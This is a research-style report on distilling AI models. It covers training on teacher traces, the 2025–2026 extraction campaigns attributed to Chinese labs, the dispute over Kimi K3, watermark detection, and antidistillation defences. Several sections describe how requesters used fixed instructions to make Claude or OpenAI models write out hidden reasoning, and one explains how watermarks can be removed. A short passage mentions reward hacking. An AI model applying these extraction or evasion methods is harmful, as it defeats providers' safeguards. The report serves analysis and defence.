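Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that 1,000 reasoning traces can be enough to fine-tune an already capable student model. They collected 59,000 questions with traces from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model whose reasoning was then visible through the API, and selected 1,000 that were well formed, difficult and varied in subject. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven GPU-hours, which cost roughly $20 to rent.

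Training on the selected thousand examples raised the student's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%, one more problem out of 30, while training on a random thousand gave 36.7%. The student trained on the selected thousand reached 56.7% without further training when the program added the word "Wait" each time the model began to end its reasoning early, then let it continue.

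A thousand solutions cannot contain much of the mathematics that AIME requires, so most of the skill must already have been in Qwen2.5. The Shanghai group tested this more directly in *LIMO* (2025) by fine-tuning two generations of Alibaba's 32B model on the same 800 or so examples. Qwen2.5 solved more than half of the AIME problems, while the older Qwen1.5 solved about a tenth. The two models were the same size, so Qwen2.5's better pretraining is the likely cause.

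A smaller student gains more from a large dataset. The OpenThoughts project, a collaboration between universities and companies, ran over a thousand controlled experiments on how to build one. Its 2025 release has 1.2 million examples in mathematics, programming and science, with traces from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on this data scored 53% on AIME 2025 and 54% on GPQA Diamond, 15.3 and 20.5 points above DeepSeek's 7B student. DeepSeek had started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, so the base model probably does not explain the difference. The small datasets that had worked well at 32B did much worse on this 7B student, so the traces seem to have supplied a good part of its skill.

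OpenThoughts found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the tests. Asking the teacher for 16 solutions to each question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. None of the methods for discarding wrong answers helped significantly, which seems to contradict the advice from NVIDIA's contest. This may be because a long trace with a wrong answer still contains many sound steps, and discarding it removes the hardest questions. In NVIDIA's contest, which used puzzles with a hidden rule, a trace that follows the wrong rule is probably more harmful.

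A teacher can be smaller than its student. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) trained a 7B model to explain solutions. Students trained on its explanations outperformed those trained on traces from models many times its size, even when the students were larger than the 7B teacher. The explanations probably helped the larger students use abilities they already had, since they are unlikely to have acquired them from a weaker model. A model's skill at solving problems is therefore a poor guide to how useful its traces will be for training.

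The student model's size does matter, though. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) ran a controlled comparison of training on reasoning traces and training on ordinary answers. It found that larger students trained on traces surpassed the performance levels at which those trained on ordinary answers plateaued.

By 2026, developers could get traces from many open-weight models, so they had reason to use a closed teacher only for what the open ones couldn't yet do. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a newsletter article by one of the developers of the open Olmo models, describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo as distilled from a mixture of open and closed models.

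### The teacher as a grader

During reinforcement learning, a program can check the student model's numerical answers, and another model can score work that a program can't judge, such as essays.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, the grader was DeepSeek's own earlier model, V3. The developers had V3 compare each pair of answers to a question four times, shuffling the order because graders often favour one position. They averaged the four verdicts and dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. They used the remaining 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and used it to score R1's attempts during reinforcement learning.

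A copier can send the same comparisons to another company's API. Hiding the teacher's reasoning does not prevent this, because the verdicts are short and arrive as ordinary text. The student trains on its own attempts, including their particular faults. It learns the teacher's judgement of what makes a good answer, which can be valuable even if it is never trained on an answer the teacher wrote.

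The drawback of training on preference scores is reward hacking, where the student finds answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek ran into this problem, so it used the scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning, and never for reasoning problems.

A teacher can also grade each token instead of the whole attempt. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and each token is scored by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, argues that this dense feedback makes training much more efficient than a single reward at the end. Wang (2026), in *OPDSearch+*, used the method to train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a live search engine. The teacher was an open-weight assistant with no special training in search. Adding reinforcement learning after this stage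 worked better than reinforcement learning alone, with a gain of 13.1% over earlier 3B models on HotpotQA, a question set that requires combining several documents.

Token-level grading requires the teacher's probabilities, which the leading APIs mostly don't return. A copier using a closed model as a grader therefore has to rely on scores or written comments on whole answers.

### Tasks and records for agents

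An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its training data is harder to collect than questions and answers because each example needs a task, a working environment, and a record of every action and its result. Wang points out that in search, results depend on live responses from the tool, which makes good records very expensive to gather in large numbers.

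A teacher can supply both the tasks and the records of solving them. For *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues took 128 public code projects whose tests all passed and introduced bugs that made some tests fail, often by having a language model rewrite part of the code. This gave them about 50,000 repair tasks that could be checked automatically by rerunning the tests. They then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on about 5,000 records of successful attempts. The student solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best result for an open-weight model at the time.

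These uses have become routine. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents, published in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that American models supplied answers, code and solutions to difficult problems, and that Chinese companies were building software to automate the process. In one of the cases, from February 2026 according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, university researchers and staff of the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to help train small models that coordinate a group of coding agents.

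An agent's actions are hard to hide because its commands often run on the customer's own computer. The customer can see those commands even if the provider conceals all the reasoning between them.

### Learning without the hidden trace

Experiments with agents suggest that hiding a model's reasoning traces makes it harder to copy, but less so than one might expect given how useful the traces are for training.

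*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) used a teacher model's records to train student models to operate websites. A student trained on the full records, including the teacher's written reasoning, completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of common types of website. A student trained without the reasoning completed 33.6%. Cutting off each passage of reasoning at 500 characters lowered the score further, to 31.0%, and cutting it off at 250 lowered it to 26.8%, probably because the student learned to stop mid-thought. When the researchers gave the teacher a larger thinking budget, the student completed only 24.4%. They attribute this to the teacher doing more hidden thinking and putting less of its reasoning into the text the student could learn from.

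OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a more direct test on the company's own models. OpenAI wanted to know how much a rival's model could learn about cyberattacks from OpenAI models' work on programming and defensive security. It trained two student models from the same pretrained model, one on the teacher's exact reasoning traces and the other on only what a customer sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and interactions with tools.

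After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the student trained on visible output. OpenAI then trained both students further, using reinforcement learning according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, and tested them with different amounts of computation per problem. *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), from the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, reports that the student trained on the exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest amount tested and did worse than the other student with less computation.

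The length of the traces may explain this reversal. A student that has learned to reason at length does well only if it has enough tokens to finish. NVIDIA saw the same problem in its contest, where long traces with the right logic failed because the model ran out of tokens. A student that learned from summaries may write less and reach an answer sooner. If so, the exact traces are most useful to a copier who can run the student for a long time on each problem, as someone looking for serious software vulnerabilities might.

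OpenAI concluded that protecting its reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The study's result at the largest amount of computation supports that, and this setting matters most for the hardest tasks. But the study also weakens the case for relying on secrecy, because on a limited budget, a copier who has only ordinary customer access and follows up with reinforcement learning can get a student as good as or better than one trained on the traces. This second route matters more as OpenAI gets better at blocking attempts to extract the traces.

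In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) fine-tuned student models on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. To preserve the students' own way of reasoning, they also penalised the students for drifting from their original outputs. Kaplan and colleagues had used a similar penalty to prevent forgetting. When reasoning was switched back on for the test, the students reasoned in their own style but acted like the teacher.

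The main test was AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps.

| Student | Teacher | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions only | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions only | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and short summaries of the reasoning | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Visible output and the API's own summaries | 7% | 48% |

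The last row uses only what the API returns to any customer of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. Training on the same data raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 3% to 28%. The student, which has 4 billion parameters and is very small by 2026 standards, had almost none of this ability before training, and its scores are still far below those of the best agents.

With the same teacher and student, adding the summaries to the actions raised the gain from 11 points to 28. Providers show summaries so that customers can follow what a model is doing, but a copier can evidently use them in place of much of the hidden trace. A provider that withheld summaries would make copying harder, but it would also make the model's work harder for customers to check, and it would still have to show them the actions.

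## Reported campaigns and what they contributed, 2025–2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say that outsiders have tried to distil their models without permission, and the companies that OpenAI and Anthropic have named are Chinese. A provider can see the requests it receives and can often work out who sent them, but it usually can't see what the sender did with the answers. It therefore has better evidence of how much data a competitor collected than of how much that data improved the competitor's model.

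### The first accusations

Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged ties to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of distillation, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of it. Nathan Lambert, an Olmo developer who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says the accusation was that DeepSeek had got the API to output hidden reasoning traces. R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek didn't need o1's traces to build a reasoning model, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used some.

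OpenAI made more specific allegations in a February 2026 memo to a US House committee. Geo News' *Is DeepSeek distilling US models to train its own models?*, which relies on Reuters' account of the memo, quotes OpenAI as alleging that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. They also allegedly hid where their requests came from. If so, they meant to train on the answers and weren't just using the product. The quoted passages don't include the number of requests.

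The same month, Google reported a 100,000-query attack on its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is far more detailed. It describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributes them to three companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Grounds for attribution |
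|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, harmless replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

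Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which produces usable traces even if they don't show how the answer was actually reached. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

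### Larger campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese companies, of which Alibaba had the largest campaign. Between May and July, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from people affiliated with Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says the results helped train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

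According to the same report, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over one ten-day period. This gave the companies a large supply of realistic prompts, which Lambert considers harder to get than answers. It also sent confidential customer data, including working passwords, to an American company without the customers' knowledge.

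Other companies used Claude less to write training text and more to help with other parts of the work. Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, had it clean up reasoning traces and judge answers. Xiaomi replayed its users' coding sessions through Claude and had it reconstruct the environments those users had worked in. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. It also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, so in that case Anthropic could probably see more than the questions and answers. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure, which may be how Anthropic knows which Qwen models the company trained.

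On 8 September, three US agencies published a joint advisory, summarised in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (named as Z.ai, its international name) have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right about the technique, but its response doesn't address the allegation about fraudulent accounts.

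OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September. It describes attempts, which began at a low volume in early July, to make OpenAI's models reproduce their protected reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI traced a core group of them to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that a single organisation was behind the whole campaign. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence for the attribution. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of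 the users had links to Moonshot.

Sixteen thousand requests is a small fraction of the number in Alibaba's campaign, but each successful request would have yielded a real reasoning trace, and s1 needed only a thousand traces. OKDIARIO reported that by November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week.

### What Chinese researchers published themselves

Reuters reviewed what Chinese institutions had written about their own work, so its evidence doesn't depend on a provider's private logs.

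AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports the results of an initial review of more than 80 military-linked papers and patents, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Researchers in a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that sorts social media posts for monitoring.

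These are narrow tasks with cheap teacher models, and the earlier experiments had already shown that imitation works well under those conditions. Some of the review's other cases seem to be of a different kind. One involved shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which is distillation in Hinton's original sense and doesn't require access to an American chatbot.

The November review of more than 300 documents, available at NDTV, found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had GPT-4 and GPT-4o produce non-Chinese training text, which they improved and graded before training smaller Qwen models on it. Government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. Reuters' sources also said that Chinese developers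 had asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

The papers show that distillation of American models is common and fairly open in China. They contain little information about the strongest Chinese models, whose developers have more reason to be discreet.

### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange is one request and one reply, so the amount of text in 13 million exchanges depends on their length. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens by February 2026. The supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times that amount would be very reasonable.

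That assumption is probably too generous for agents, because an agent's program usually resends the whole history of the task at every step. Suppose a coding task takes 50 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens. The exchanges grow from 1,000 tokens to 50,000 and total 1.275 million, an average of 25,500 per exchange, which is at the top of Lambert's range. But without the repetition, the record contains only 50,000 tokens, or 1,000 per exchange, and training a student model on the same history again adds little.

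The joint advisory's wording also fits the lower figure better. It describes billions of tokens through millions of requests, or roughly a thousand tokens per request, although the agencies were clearly giving loose figures.

| Company and period | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 each | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, to February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5–3.8 billion |
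| Moonshot, to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax, to February 2026 | 13 million | 13 billion | 130–325 billion |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.4 billion | 4–10 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 1,510–3,775 billion |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 23 billion | 230–575 billion |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34–85 billion |
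| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 121–303 billion |

At the lower figure, DeepSeek's first campaign was about the size of the largest dataset in Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 experiment. At 10,000 tokens each, R1's 800,000 distillation samples would total 8 billion tokens, and the 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples would total 12 billion. Even at the lower figure, MiniMax had collected about as much as the best published reasoning datasets contain, and Alibaba had collected more than ten times as much.

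These totals cover only what Anthropic saw, and the totals for all American models are surely higher. But much of the traffic never became training data. Most of Zhipu's exchanges were for cleaning up traces it already had, and some of Alibaba's requests were for help with its own research. Rejection sampling would have removed more of the outputs.

### How much the data is worth

Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a model of that size and guessed that a small team had been experimenting. He thought Moonshot's and MiniMax's data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but still didn't think it was crucial to what the Chinese companies had achieved.

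One of his reasons is that collected answers are hard to use. Researchers have often found that outputs from a particular teacher unexpectedly make the student worse. Another is that reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts, which take most of the computing power to generate and can't be replaced with text from someone else's model.

He returned to the question after Kimi K3 came out, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He wrote that supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers gives a model its first reasoning habits, and that the datasets typically contain about a million prompts. (At 50 exchanges per task, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would make 460,000 tasks.) This fine-tuning helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own, such as research-level physics. A long process of filtering, further fine-tuning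 and reinforcement learning follows, and as developers put more into that process, the initial fine-tuning accounts for less of the final result.

Distillation also saves a company computing power, and Lambert thinks this matters more to Chinese companies than to others. They have money but can't buy enough advanced chips, and an API lets them pay to run a large model on American chips.

Anthropic disagrees about the size of the benefit. In February it wrote that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it said that distillation in its own experiments had produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It hasn't published those experiments in a form that others can check, so outsiders can't tell how strong the student model was to begin with,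 which greatly affects the size of the gains.

Both sides have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls on chips, which are easier to argue for if Chinese progress depends on American models. Lambert builds open models, partly with synthetic data from other companies' APIs.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any previous open-weight model, and its benchmark scores were close to those of the best American models. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that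 he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform that could switch between ways of reaching American models.

Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to train K3. Moonshot denied the claim and credited its own innovations. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several researchers also objected to the lack of evidence.

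The main problem with the accusation is that Anthropic had re-released Fable 5 only 15 days before K3's launch. Moonshot could easily have collected a million answers in that time, but fine-tuning on a teacher's answers comes early in post-training. After this stage, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of technical notes on the model, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions for different subjects and levels of effort, then combined them through on-policy distillation. Completing all of this and testing a 2.8-trillion-parameter model within two weeks seems close to impossible. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models.

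However, fifteen days is the shortest plausible window. Fable 5 had been available earlier, and people were training on its outputs by the middle of June. The record for lordx64's *Qwable-v1* (2026), a hobbyist's version of an Alibaba model, lists a dataset of Fable 5 outputs and dates from 15 June at the latest. Moonshot could therefore have started at least a month before K3's launch. That is still little time, and a pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV wrote that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. If that is true, Fable 5 can have influenced only the last stages of K3's development.

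### K3 calls itself Claude

Suspicion had started before Kratsios's post, when a screenshot circulated of K3 introducing itself as Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, then found in a statistical analysis that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Another user got this answer about one time in ten, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*. A figure of 15% also circulated, for instance in ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*.

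A student model can learn to use its teacher's name in the same way it learns to use numbered lists, and reasoning traces in particular may mention which model is answering. Lambert thinks training on final answers alone would probably not produce this effect, so to him the effect suggests that Moonshot had obtained Claude's reasoning.

A model may also call itself Claude for other reasons. A hidden instruction at the start of a conversation can tell any model to do so, so a single screenshot proves very little. The web contains many conversations with Claude, and a model can pick up the name from ordinary pretraining data. It can also get the name second-hand, from public datasets such as the one behind Qwable or from another student model.

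Another possible explanation is that Claude wrote some of the answers attributed to K3. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot had been passing some customers' requests to Claude. In the days before the weights came out, people could test K3 only through Moonshot's service. If Moonshot relayed a tenth of the test questions, K3 would seem to call itself Claude 10% of the time even if it never did. Anthropic gives no dates for the ten-day period it describes, and nobody outside the company knows what share of the traffic Moonshot relayed. Tests on the downloaded weights avoid this problem.

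The name also does not identify the version, since "I am Claude" is equally consistent with training on Fable 5, an older Opus model or transcripts from 2025. A developer can hide a student's origin by deleting every mention of the teacher from the training data, so a model whose outputs never include the name Claude may still have been trained on Claude's outputs.

### Comparing the text

A second kind of test looks at how the suspect writes instead of what it calls itself. One common measure is cross-entropy, the same quantity that a student minimises in training. If the suspect model uses each word or phrase $w$ with frequency $s(w)$ and a possible teacher uses it with frequency $t(w)$, the cross-entropy is

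$$H(s,t) = -\sum_w s(w)\ln t(w)$$

The lower it is, the better the teacher's habits predict the suspect's text. Suppose three models open their answers in one of three ways:

| Opening | Suspect | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with the answer | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Restates the question | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Compliments the user | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Cross-entropy with the suspect (nats) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.79 |

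The suspect's cross-entropy with itself, 0.90, is the lowest possible value. Of the two models, only model A comes very close to it, so model A is more likely to be the teacher. A real test would use thousands of words and phrases.

The user who had counted the names K3 gave itself also compared many models' answers in this way, and found K3's results very suspicious. But similar text is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because developers who hire the same kinds of raters or buy the same public data will end up with similar models. The test also can't show whether the suspect learned from model A or both learned from a third model.

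Shared oddities are more convincing, because two developers have no reason to arrive at them separately. One example is the "boson" error in Wallace and colleagues' copy of Systran, and Mowshowitz collected a few comparable examples for K3. Jan Betley, a researcher who tests models for unexpected traits, and colleagues asked K3 about a possible collapse of the AI market. Like Claude, K3 gave a collapse a lower probability when the question was about investing in Anthropic. A Chinese company would have little obvious reason to train its model to favor Anthropic's shares. Another user noticed that K3's reasoning, like Claude's, tends to end with decisions about formatting.

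A fair test would include earlier Kimi models and unrelated open-weight models as controls. If they show the same preference for Anthropic, it probably comes from the web. Testing the White House's claim about Fable would also require comparing K3 with each version of Claude separately.

### Watermarks in training text

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 21 July that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. He may have meant only that the Chinese models call themselves Claude or ChatGPT. In the technical sense, a watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider deliberately puts into its model's text, and it can carry over to a model trained on that text.

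A typical watermarking scheme uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red halves at every step. The provider's model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count them. Ordinary text is about 50% green, and watermarked text is more than that. A student model trained on watermarked text learns some of this bias, so its own output also contains slightly more green tokens than ordinary text.

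For $g$ green tokens out of $n$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

If 51% of the student's text is green, $z$ is 2 with 10,000 tokens, and an unmarked model would score at least that high by chance about 2% of the time. With 100,000 tokens, $z$ is 6.3 and the probability is below one in a billion. A tester who can generate plenty of text can therefore detect a very faint trace. Repeated phrases should count only once, because the same words always produce the same division.

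Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this on fine-tuned language models in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. When they had the student's weights, they could detect the watermark with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even if only 5% of the training text carried it. K3's weights are public, so a provider that had watermarked its outputs could run this test on K3 now.

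A positive result would be far better evidence than a name, because chance and shared taste can't produce it. It would still only identify the text, not who collected it, so a company that had bought transcripts or scraped them from the web would also test positive. Only the holder of the key can run the test, and outsiders would have to trust the result unless the provider disclosed the key. A determined copier can also remove the watermark. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* by paraphrasing the training text in a targeted way, or by cancelling the student's learned preference when it generates text.

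### What came out after the weights

Moonshot published K3's weights as promised, which let outsiders examine its design. Some of the improvement clearly has nothing to do with Claude. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a change to how the network's layers pass on their results. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, this change matched the performance of a standard design with 20% less training compute. Moonshot puts the total improvement in efficiency over its previous generation at about 2.5 times, and K3 is also very large.

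The September disclosures strengthen the case that Moonshot trained on Claude in some form. Anthropic reports over 23 million exchanges between May and July and a system for extracting Claude's reasoning from saved conversations. But the disclosures don't support the White House's more specific claim about Fable. Anthropic says the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models, and the only case in its report involving Fable is an abandoned attempt by Zhipu to collect cybersecurity answers. OpenAI's data can't explain K3 either, because the surge OpenAI attributes partly to Moonshot came eight days after K3 launched.

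The evidence makes it likely that K3 learned from Claude Opus. The only public evidence that it also learned from Fable is Kratsios's statement, which the timetable makes hard to believe. The government may have better information that it hasn't released.

How much Claude contributed is harder to say. Mowshowitz thought K3 had learned largely from Fable, but that distillation was far from a full explanation of its performance. He quotes a breakdown by the researcher Gavin Leech, who guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. Leech assigned only 3 of those 15 points to imitating outputs and the rest to using American models as graders and judges. He guessed that training that targets benchmarks too closely accounted for 25% of the gains. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, also wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance,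 though he had joined OpenAI and had little to gain by saying so.

Greenblatt tried to isolate the contribution of pretraining by looking at mathematics that a model has to do without writing out any working, where imitating another model's reasoning style helps little. He placed K3's pretraining about halfway between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, or around eight months behind. Mowshowitz judged the later stages of training to be closer to the frontier. One would expect this pattern if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's outputs, since imitation data mostly helps after pretraining, but good reinforcement learning could also produce it.

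### The gap between open and closed models

Chinese open-weight models have been getting closer to the best closed ones. Shortly before K3, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. That estimate covers narrow cybersecurity tasks, where open models do relatively well. On a longer simulated attack, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model seven months older.

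K3 narrowed the gap on some measures. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer reports that K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines independent tests. Fable 5 scored 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9 and Claude Opus 4.8 55.7. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Fable 5 on one set of long programming tasks, 42% to 35%. Mowshowitz thought such scores flattered K3 because Moonshot ran everything at maximum effort. He estimated the real gap at four months or more, most likely six. A preliminary result on another combined index, from Epoch AI, also put the gap at six months and placed K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. K3's performance therefore doesn't need a special explanation such as access to Fable. The trend itself could still owe something to distillation, because Chinese companies had been practising it for years.

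One US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. The September advisory calls the practice a critical part of China's industrial policy, according to CyberScoop. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disputed that distillation was the main reason, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

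The disagreement is about how good these models would have been without the American data, and no one has published an experiment that would answer this. The closest is DeepSeek's comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning on a 32B model, which shows how much a teacher can add to a fairly weak student. It is weaker evidence about a company that has a much larger base model and good reinforcement learning of its own, and that can also get traces from open-weight models without using fraudulent accounts.

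The second view fits the public evidence better. Distillation probably saved Chinese companies months of work on particular skills, especially agentic coding, which nearly all the campaigns targeted. But it can't have produced their base models. Anthropic's exchange counts measure only how much data the companies collected, so they don't establish how much it helped.

In a White House memo from April, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation is the main cause of the narrowing gap, effective blocking should widen the gap again. It was still narrowing when K3 came out in July, but Alibaba was then sending Claude up to 3 million requests a day, so the blocking had hardly begun to work.

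## Technical defences against distillation, 2025–2026

Kratsios's prediction that distilled models would fall behind depends on American companies being able to block distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July 2026 that technology could solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

Distillation is hard to prevent because the correct, well-explained answers that customers pay for are also good training examples. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, points out that distillation copies the mapping from prompts to answers, which is also what makes the model useful. Providers have trouble turning copiers away, too, because a request to fix a Python function looks the same whether the sender needs the function or a training example.

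Academic researchers have mostly studied output perturbation, which alters the teacher model's answers so that a student model learns less from them. Companies rely more on hiding the model's reasoning and on detecting copiers by patterns across many requests.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a well-known form of output perturbation in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and it picks one at random. Their method biases the teacher's choice towards tokens that would make a student worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics, if the student trained on them.

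Write $c$ for the text so far and $v$ for a candidate next token. Ordinary sampling at temperature $T$ draws $v$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\log p(v \mid c)/T)$. Antidistillation sampling adds a term:

$$\tilde p(v \mid c) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(v \mid c)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(v \mid c)\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ estimates how much training on $v$ would harm the student, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher samples as usual.

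The defender has no access to the real student, so it estimates $\Delta$ with a small model of its own, called the proxy student. Let $\phi$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\phi)$ its loss on the task, measured for instance on a set of solved mathematics problems. One training step on $v$ moves the weights slightly in the direction $\nabla \log q_\phi(v \mid c)$. To a first approximation, that changes the task loss in proportion to

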